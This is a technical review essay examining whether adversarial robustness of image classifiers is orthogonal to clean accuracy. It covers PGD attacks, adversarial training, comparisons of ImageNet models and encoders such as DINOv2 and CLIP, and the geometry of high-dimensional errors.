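# Is adversarial robustness a measure of machine learning progress orthogonal to accuracy?

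## The claim and what it would take to be true

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign photographs labels such as "truck" or "panda". Researchers usually evaluate these programs by their accuracy, the share of test photographs they label correctly. Around 2013, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could mislead highly accurate classifiers. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong even though the right answer is still the same.

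*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., February 2019) called robustness "a measure of progress in machine learning that is orthogonal to performance". Most of the paper is practical advice on testing defences. It makes this claim in a single sentence and doesn't define "orthogonal". In geometry the word means "at right angles", but people also use it loosely for anything that is separate from something else. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on which meaning one picks.

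### The argument behind the claim

The sentence closes a short argument, which runs in four steps:

1. In performance, people and machines are close on many widely studied problems, such as Go, chess and the classification of natural images.
2. Under attack they are far apart. Even where a machine beats people on accuracy, an adversary can often push it down to random guessing, well below the least informed human.
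3. This suggests that people and machines reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways.
4. Robustness therefore tracks a kind of progress that performance does not.

A footnote to step 2 concedes that some adversarial examples also appear to fool people who have little time to look. Step 3 was already familiar from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow and two co-authors drew much the same conclusion. They compared accurate classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade that works on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that would hardly ever appear in such data.

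The inference in step 3 goes slightly too far. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a network that had learned all and only the concepts people use would not be open to these attacks. A network that is open to them has therefore learned something else, but it may have learned human concepts as well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label very well but that people cannot make sense of and a small change can disrupt. A network can use these patterns together with human ones. That is still a difference between people and machines, but a less sweeping one than the Potemkin village comparison suggests.

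Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. The first three steps compare machines with people, but showing that robustness and accuracy vary independently would require comparing machines with one another. The argument also rests on an unstated premise, that making a machine more robust makes it decide more as people do. The machine might instead become robust in a way that is just as unlike human vision.

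Carlini and colleagues gave two other reasons for studying robustness. The first was security, since somebody may want a malware detector to pass a malicious file or an ad-blocker to let an advertisement through. The second was worst-case testing. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but an adversary searching for it may well find it. Of the three reasons, only measuring progress requires robustness to be orthogonal to accuracy, because a measure that duplicated accuracy would add nothing. The owner of a spam filter should worry about attacks even if accuracy predicts robustness perfectly.

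That reason has since become somewhat less prominent. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), again including Carlini, named two valid reasons for research on adversarial attacks, real-world security and scientific understanding, and allowed that there might be more. They did not list progress towards human-level ability.

### Attackers, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which states the limits on what an attacker may change, know and aim for. Carlini and colleagues asked for one even in research unrelated to security, because a claim of robustness against unspecified attacks is either untestable or trivially false. An attacker without limits could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

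The most common threat model for images assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can change every pixel slightly. A digital colour image stores three brightness values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any of these values. In symbols, the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest one, ignoring signs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of robust classifiers that uses a budget of 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs. Researchers choose budgets this small so that the true label should stay the same.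 If the budget were half the brightness range, an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

Now take a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that $f$ classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy is the share of images that $f$ classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

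$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\}$$

The minimum makes this a worst-case measure. One harmful change, among all the permitted ones, costs the classifier the whole image.

Real attackers do not keep within a set limit on pixel changes, and researchers who use the definition know this. Carlini and colleagues defended it by arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Passing the test is necessary for real-world robustness but far from sufficient.

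### How an attack searches, and how a model trains against it

Nobody can find the minimum by trying everything. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 brightness values. With 17 permitted settings for each, a budget of 8/255 covers up to about $10^{3780}$ variants of a single photograph. Researchers search instead, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. PGD works on the model's loss, a number that rises as the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Ordinary training adjusts the model to lower the loss. PGD leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

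1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each brightness value, the direction in which a slight shift would raise the loss.
3. Shift every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted setting. This is the "projection".
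5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds. The attack succeeds if the model mislabels the result.

Written as one line, with $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\Pi$ for the projection, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

If a brightness value is 120 and the budget is 8, the attacker can use anything from 112 to 128. If the random start puts the value at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. All 3,072 values move at once, each up or down according to its own gradient.

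Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Where ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The trainer solves the outer minimisation, using attacks that approximately solve the inner maximisation. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Each update changes the model, so the old attacks no longer fit it and the trainer generates new ones. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the update by showing that, if the loss is smooth enough, the gradient at the worst-case input indicates how to lower the worst-case loss.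 Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds worst cases only approximately, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

On CIFAR-10, a network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of the images correctly.

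### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If PGD finds a harmful change, the model has certainly failed on that image, but PGD can also miss harmful changes that exist. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack brings the bound closer to the true value. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against 20 steps. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. It lowered the measured robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group to 44.04%, from a reported 47.04%.

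For very small networks, it is possible to measure how much PGD overestimates robustness. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact method that, given enough time, determines whether an adversarial example exists for a given image. One classifier of handwritten digits, tested with a budget of 0.4 of the brightness range, had a clean accuracy of 73.87%. Its robust accuracy was 60.78% when measured with PGD but 51.02% when measured exactly, so PGD missed adversarial examples for almost a tenth of the test set. For a network of the same design tested with a budget of 0.1, the gap was only about a quarter of a percentage point. Methods that prove a model safe can underestimate robustness instead. The best earlier one could guarantee a robust accuracy of only 37.51% for the first classifier.

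Overestimating robustness by the same amount for every model would matter little to the question of orthogonality, but uneven overestimates can distort the answer. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, warned that a model may make a particular attack's search harder while remaining just as easy to fool, and several defences with impressive scores later failed for this reason. If such models also tend to have high clean accuracy, or low, the overestimates can create a spurious correlation between accuracy and robustness or hide a real one. Researchers' tests of new attacks still often have methodological flaws, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

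### Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy

One of the changes within any budget is no change at all, $\delta = 0$. An image that the model already gets wrong therefore counts against it under attack as well, and robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, expressed the relation through errors. Robust error is the sum of natural error, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted change can carry them across. Restated for accuracies:

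$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{boundary error}$$

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the two cannot be fully independent. A classifier with 60% clean accuracy, for example, cannot reach 61% robust accuracy. Across models ranging from very poor to very good, this ceiling alone would tend to produce some positive correlation, even if each model's robust accuracy fell at random below it.

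Robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy, though. Zhang and colleagues built an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label flips after every interval of length ε. A classifier that has learned the pattern has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%, because an attacker can move any input past a flip. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both. The example is a weak guide to real images because the attacker moves the input to a point where the correct label is different, which the definition of an adversarial example excludes. But it does show that perfect clean accuracy is arithmetically compatible with zero robust accuracy.

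One can try to separate robustness from clean accuracy by choosing another measure. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make a model do what the attacker wants, because clean accuracy affects robust accuracy. The 20-step attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues succeeds on (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or about 48%, of the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. Another option is the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the model changes its answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes this distance as a property of the classifier alone, since it does not depend on a budget. But both measures rate a classifier that calls everything a cat as perfectly robust, because it never changes its answer and so no attack on it can succeed. Robust accuracy avoids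 this problem because it depends on clean accuracy.

### Three senses of "orthogonal"

In the most literal sense, "orthogonal" means *uncorrelated across models*. One can test this by measuring standard and adversarial accuracy for many models and checking whether one helps predict the other. After subtracting the average from each list of scores, the correlation coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so a coefficient of zero is a right angle. A strong correlation, positive or negative, would refute the claim in this sense. If the most accurate models were reliably the least robust, people might see accuracy and robustness as separate matters, but a model's accuracy would still predict its robustness, and the angle would be close to 180 degrees instead of 90.

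A correlation near zero between standard and robust accuracy, across a varied set of models tested under the same threat model with a strong attack, would be evidence for orthogonality. The result can depend on which models are included. If none was trained with adversarial training or any other defence, a perturbation budget of 8/255 may bring them all close to zero robust accuracy, leaving hardly any variation to correlate with standard accuracy. If the set also includes adversarially trained models, a negative correlation may reflect little more than the training method.

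Robustness and accuracy are *separately improvable* if engineers can raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, and the other way round. Mądry and colleagues came close with handwritten digits, using attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. After ordinary training, their network had 99.2% clean accuracy and at most 6.4% robust accuracy. After adversarial training, it withstood the strongest attack they tried on 89.3% of the images, and clean accuracy fell only slightly, to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10 the same method lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. This is evidence against separate improvability only for that method, since a better one might avoid the loss. A lasting refutation would take a proof that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues,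 2018) proves such a trade-off for a simple artificial setting, but it leaves open whether photographs resemble that setting.

It would be equally damaging to the claim if models could gain robustness only by making fewer ordinary mistakes, because accuracy would then already measure that progress. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reported that some researchers were convinced of a fundamental trade-off between robustness and accuracy, while others were convinced of a positive link, and that both sides had theoretical results on artificial data. They called robustness "a complementary objective" to good performance on new data. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a model whose robust accuracy has caught up with its clean accuracy can become more robust only by becoming more accurate. The CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, was far from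 that point.

In the remaining sense, "orthogonal" means *measuring a different property*. Height and weight measure different things even though they correlate strongly. Robustness could likewise measure something about how a model reaches its answers that accuracy doesn't, however strongly the two correlate. This sense fits the 2019 argument best, because that argument relies on a difference in how people and machines decide. Pairs of models with similar accuracy and very different robustness would support this reading, if there were also independent signs that the models rely on different features of the image. Tsipras and colleagues reported such signs, finding that the features robust models learned tended to match human perception better.

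The claim would be weaker if adversarial examples turned out to be ordinary errors that lie close to the original image. Every classifier gets some noisy images wrong. If the distance from a photograph to the nearest error is about what the error rate on noisy images predicts, then robust accuracy is an indirect measure of that error rate, and we need no separate property to explain it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes a case of this sort. It links robustness to accuracy on corrupted images, so adversarial training could still lower accuracy on clean ones. Another weakness of the 2019 argument for the claim is its premise that more robust machines make decisions more like people do. If robust classifiers turned out to decide no more like humans than standard ones do, robustness might still measure a different property, but that property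 would not be progress towards human-level ability.

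## Eighteen ImageNet classifiers compared

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested whether accuracy brings robustness by attacking 18 ImageNet classifiers in the same way and comparing the results with their accuracy. This was a year before Carlini and colleagues called robustness orthogonal to performance. The classifiers spanned five years of rapid progress, from AlexNet (2012), which set off the boom in deep neural networks, to NASNet (2017). They belonged to seven families of architecture (the layout of a network's layers) and had between 0.5 million and 144 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%. All 18 were trained without any defence against attack.

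### How far an image has to change

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 test images at random and attacked each model on the ones it classified correctly. The stronger attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of these images for every model, so success rates barely differed between models. Su and colleagues instead compared the models by distortion, the size of the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. Higher distortion means a more robust model. In the main comparison, the attacker had to make the model give a particular wrong label, picked at random. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could succeed with smaller changes.

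The comparison used three measures of distortion. The first was the largest change to any single brightness value, found by running an iterative attack closely related to PGD and searching for the smallest budget that fooled the model. The second was the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and David Wagner, searched for the change that made this length smallest. The third was CLEVER, a statistical method that runs no attack and estimates a size below which no change should fool the model. The attacks can overstate robustness, whereas CLEVER approaches the true value from below, so a pattern that appears in all three measures is less likely to come from weak attacks.

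### A line through six models

For the PGD-like attack, the fitted relation was

$$\text{distortion} = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1-\text{clean accuracy})$$

with distortion as a fraction of the brightness range. The term in brackets is the error rate. Its logarithm is negative and falls further as the error rate shrinks, so more accurate models have lower distortion. Halving the error rate lowers distortion by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02, which is five steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The last column below gives the value of the formula for each of the six models behind the fit.

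| Model | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Distortion on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 56.9% | 9.6/255 |
| VGG 19 | 2014 | 144 million | 71.1% | 6.6/255 |
| VGG 16 | 2014 | 138 million | 71.5% | 6.5/255 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 2016 | 61 million | 77.8% | 4.7/255 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | 56 million | 80.4% | 3.8/255 |
| NASNet | 2017 | 89 million | 82.7% | 2.8/255 |

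The lines for the other two measures slope in the same direction but differ in steepness. NASNet's distortion in the table is less than a third of AlexNet's, while its score on the CLEVER line is about half of AlexNet's. Su and colleagues concluded that there is a clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and that better accuracy "in general reduces robustness".

The fitted line is weaker evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness than it looks. Su and colleagues fitted it to the six models on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other model in the set beat on both accuracy and distortion. Such a frontier slopes downwards by definition, because if a more accurate model also had higher distortion, the less accurate one would not be on the frontier. Eighteen models with accuracy and robustness drawn at random would usually produce a downward slope too. The line's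 steepness and logarithmic shape are findings about these six models, but its direction follows from the way they were selected.

The rest of the set does not show a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 models, while MobileNet-0.50-160, with almost the same clean accuracy (59.1%), was among the most vulnerable on every measure. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks tended to be more accurate and slightly more robust, as measured by distortion under the PGD-like attack. ResNet-v2's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152.

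Architecture mattered more to robustness than size. Models in the same family had similar robustness even when their depth and parameter count differed a lot, whereas AlexNet, ResNet-v2-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2 had very different distortions despite having about 60 million parameters each. Some of the apparent effect of architecture may come from image resolution and training methods, which also differ between families.

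A more accurate model classifies more of the difficult images correctly, and those may lie close to its decision boundary, which would lower its average distortion. Su and colleagues ruled out this explanation by showing that the pattern stayed the same on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly.

A larger limitation is that none of the models had been trained to resist attacks, so the comparison is between fragile models and slightly less fragile ones. It gives good reason to doubt that the accuracy gains of 2012 to 2017 made models robust, but it doesn't show whether developers could have achieved both accuracy and robustness if they had tried.

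### Why accuracy need not bring robustness

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offers a simple explanation of how an accurate model can be so fragile. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and answers according to the sign of the total, called the score. An attacker who may move each of $n$ inputs by ε raises the score most by moving every input in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have an average absolute size of $m$, then

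$$\text{shift in score} = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

The budget ε does not depend on the number of inputs, but the shift grows in proportion to it.

A typical ImageNet classifier takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and the attacker moves each input by one brightness step, 1/255, in the worst direction, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the direction of each step is random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. The worst direction is 388 times as effective as a random one, which is also how a model can do well on noisy images and still have an error very close to each of them.

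In logistic regression, a standard linear method that turns the score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 is enough to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer from 95% to 5%. The random shift would change that confidence by less than 0.1 percentage points.

To bring a linear classifier to its decision boundary, an attacker has to move each input by the absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Higher resolution adds inputs, but it helps the attacker only if scores on natural images grow more slowly than that sum. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly gives the condition for small adversarial changes as a score that is small relative to the size of the weights.

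Training for accuracy does little to prevent this. Suppose that two neighbouring inputs have the same value in every natural photograph, and that both have a weight of 0.01. Changing the weights to 0.11 and −0.09 leaves the score of every natural photograph unchanged, so clean accuracy stays the same. But the sum of the absolute weights rises from 0.02 to 0.20, so an attacker who raises one input and lowers the other can now change the score ten times as much with changes of the same size. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are only nearly equal, but the same principle applies, because robustness, unlike accuracy, also depends on the scores of images that don't occur naturally.

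The experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* fit this account well for simple models. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong when an attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. A deep network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% wrong under a one-step attack that treats the network as linear. Adversarial training reduced that error rate to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise hardly helped, as one would expect if random changes barely move the score. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

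Goodfellow and his co-authors also argued that progress in accuracy had not solved the problem because developers prefer components that behave almost linearly. These components are easy to train, but in their view they also make networks easy to attack. Networks built from units that respond only near a particular point were much less confident when fooled, but they generalised poorly.

The linear account is more doubtful for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested it on small networks for digits and CIFAR-10. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces, and the paper's method finds every exact point where a straight line between two images crosses from one piece to another. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. Instead, the line between them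 crossed many pieces, generally more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The slopes along the line differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces, so they were closer to linear.

The linearity account also has trouble explaining transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. On this account, examples transfer because different networks learn roughly the same linear function from the same data. But Su and colleagues tried all 306 ordered pairs of their models and found that most adversarial examples transferred only within a family, the main exception being those made for VGG networks. The claim that deep networks fail because they are too linear looks wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Many small changes can still add up, which is enough to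 show that high accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

### A wider and newer set of classifiers

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy* and found a positive rank correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness, opposite in direction to the 2018 line. Their robustness score is the geometric mean of accuracy under a one-step attack and accuracy under PGD, divided by clean accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy largely removes the ceiling it sets on robust accuracy, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain the correlation. Adversarially trained models do not explain it either, because they combine low accuracy with high robustness, which makes the correlation less positive.

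The positive correlation counts against orthogonality in the sense of *uncorrelated across models*. It does not follow that raising a model's accuracy will make it more robust, because the effect depended heavily on how the accuracy came about. Hesse and colleagues compared groups of matching models that differed in one aspect of training:

| Change in training | Clean accuracy | Robustness score |
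|---|---|---|
| More labelled images (transformers) | 81% → 84% | 21% → 17% |
| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 81% → 84% | 16% → 24% |
| Longer training with an improved recipe | 79% → 80% | 12% → 47% |
| Adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 12% → 52% |

Accuracy rose by the same three points in the first two rows, but robustness fell in the first and rose in the second, although the drop for transformers (a type of network that has rivalled older designs since 2020) is statistically weak. Most strikingly, the improved recipe appears to bring almost as much robustness as adversarial training without reducing accuracy. However, models trained with this recipe did extremely badly on images with ordinary blur and noise, where their score fell from 50% of clean accuracy to 6%. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves decision boundaries away from the training images.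 Alternatively, it may make the attack's search harder without making the models much harder to fool, a problem Uesato and colleagues warned about. Hesse and colleagues did check their robustness score against AutoAttack and reported very similar conclusions overall.

The data from Hesse and colleagues don't follow the 2018 trend. Extended to higher accuracy, the 2018 formula gives zero as the distortion needed to fool a model with about 88% accuracy. But EVA02-B/14, which they tested, has a clean accuracy of 88% and a robustness score of 21%, well above the average for ordinary supervised models in most of their comparisons.

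### More data, larger models and weaker attacks

Since 2018 developers have trained image models on far more data, and Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether this had made them more robust. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six types of attack:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
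- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image
- manipulations with objects from another image collection
- corruptions such as blur and noise
- changes of style, such as drawings of the same kind of object

These were black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients. The attacks could change an image by any amount, as long as its meaning stayed the same.

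The average attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But larger models are usually trained on more data (correlation 0.59), so each figure partly reflects the other factor. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of model size fell only slightly, to 12.5. By that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, which is more than 18,000 times larger, would lower the attack success rate by only about two points.

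The most robust classifier was the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion parameters and an attack success rate of 10.3%. Meta trained it on 142 million curated images, far fewer than many less robust models were trained on. Most versions of CLIP, which is trained on images and captions from the web, were less robust than the amount of their data would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues took this as a sign that data quality matters more than quantity. The evidence that model size matters is somewhat clearer, because all versions of DINOv2 were trained on the same images and the larger ones were more robust.

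Most of these attacks apply the same kind of change to every model and do not search for each model's weak points. Blurred photographs and drawings are better described as distribution shift, a difference between training and test data that no attacker has optimised. They are more like the coin tosses in the linear example than the worst direction, though much larger. Progress on them is useful but might not improve worst-case robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues called for tests with gradient-based attacks to see whether their trends hold.

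### Modern image encoders under full-knowledge attacks

Tests with such attacks on the same families of models gave very different results. DINOv2 and CLIP are image encoders, which turn a photograph into a list of numbers that other programs use for classification, search or captioning. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a small version of DINOv2 with 50 steps of PGD, full knowledge of the model and a budget of 3/255. Its accuracy on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, fell from 94.89% to 0.00%.

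Belousov and colleagues also tested versions of DINOv2 with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters on image retrieval, the task of finding other photographs of the same landmark. On a scale where 100% is a perfect ranking, the smallest version scored 84.5% and the largest 88.9% on unaltered images. Under every attack all three fell below 1.6%, so size did not help. DINOv2 had the best results against the black-box attacks of Zimmerli and colleagues but almost no robustness against an attacker who can compute gradients.

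Ordinary image editing does far less harm to these encoders. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and DINOv2 on nine kinds of edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in contrast. It reported that glass blur, which makes an image look as if it were seen through rough glass, reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier by 9.4%, and it considered even that a lack of robustness. Glass blur is plainly visible, while the changes that reduced DINOv2's accuracy to zero are almost impossible to see.

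*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) allows a closer comparison because it tested the same CLIP encoder before and after adversarial training. It used two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, with full access to the model. The adversarial training took two further passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally. One robust version, TeCoA, was trained with the ImageNet labels. The other, FARE, was trained without labels to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one.

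| Version of CLIP | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% |

Comparing TeCoA's higher clean accuracy with the original CLIP's is unfair because the original had never trained on ImageNet labels. FARE is more informative. Its clean accuracy is within a point of the original's, while its robust accuracy at 2/255 is 46 points higher, so robustness on ImageNet was *separately improvable* with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The loss was larger on 13 other collections of images, where FARE's clean accuracy averaged 67.0%, compared with 73.1% for the original. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 on those collections averaged 43.1%, compared with zero for the original.

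## Random noise and concentric spheres

Two papers argue that adversarial examples are ordinary errors that happen to lie close to the original image. Goodfellow co-wrote the first and Carlini the second, and both later signed the 2019 claim that robustness is orthogonal to performance. The first paper came a year before that claim and the second a month before it.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

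In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled "Adversarial Spheres"), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced photographs with artificial data. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, which represents a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

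A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the correct label cannot change. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. That is much closer than the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere, which were 1.25 apart.

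Errors can be this rare and this near because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If any two opposite points on a unit sphere in 500 dimensions are chosen as poles, a random point's height above or below the equator is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, so almost the whole surface lies close to the equator. If a classifier's errors form a cap around one pole and cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, which leaves it very close to most other points.

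A classical theorem shows that no other arrangement of the errors keeps them further away on average. For any classifier with error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere, where $\mu$ is at most one half, the average distance to an error in $n$ dimensions is therefore at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$, which is 2.33 for an error rate of 1%. The bound holds for every classifier, whatever its architecture or training. Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires an error rate of about one in 600,000.

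Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and all came close to the bound. So a network can become much more robust on the spheres only by making fewer errors.

One of the three designs was simple enough to analyse exactly. After a suitable rotation of the input, it computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ from the 500 coordinates $z_i$ and classifies the point as on the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly if each coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data it learned such coefficients, and no adversarial examples remained. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. But an attacker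 can move the point so that more of its length lies in the coordinates with the worst coefficients.

Gilmer and colleagues started this network with correct coefficients and then trained it in the ordinary way. Its average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. No realistic test could distinguish an error rate of $10^{-20}$ from zero, so even on a task where the true error rate limits robustness, an attack can reveal a flaw that doesn't show up in measured accuracy.

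### Photographs are not spread like a sphere

The theorem depends on data that vary equally in all directions, but images of handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. Errors far out in one of those few directions can be far from nearly every image. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that would cover 1% of digit images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3, so its errors were much closer than its error rate required.

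Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, did the same for CIFAR-10 under the usual budget of 8/255. They looked for a region containing about 5% of the test images, with as few other images as possible within 8/255 of it. For the best region they found, the images inside it or within that distance made up only 6.3% of the test images. A classifier whose errors filled that region would have a robust accuracy of almost 94%, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8%. An earlier search, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), had got 18.1% rather than 6.3%, but that was already low enough to conclude that geometry was not the only reason why existing classifiers were vulnerable.

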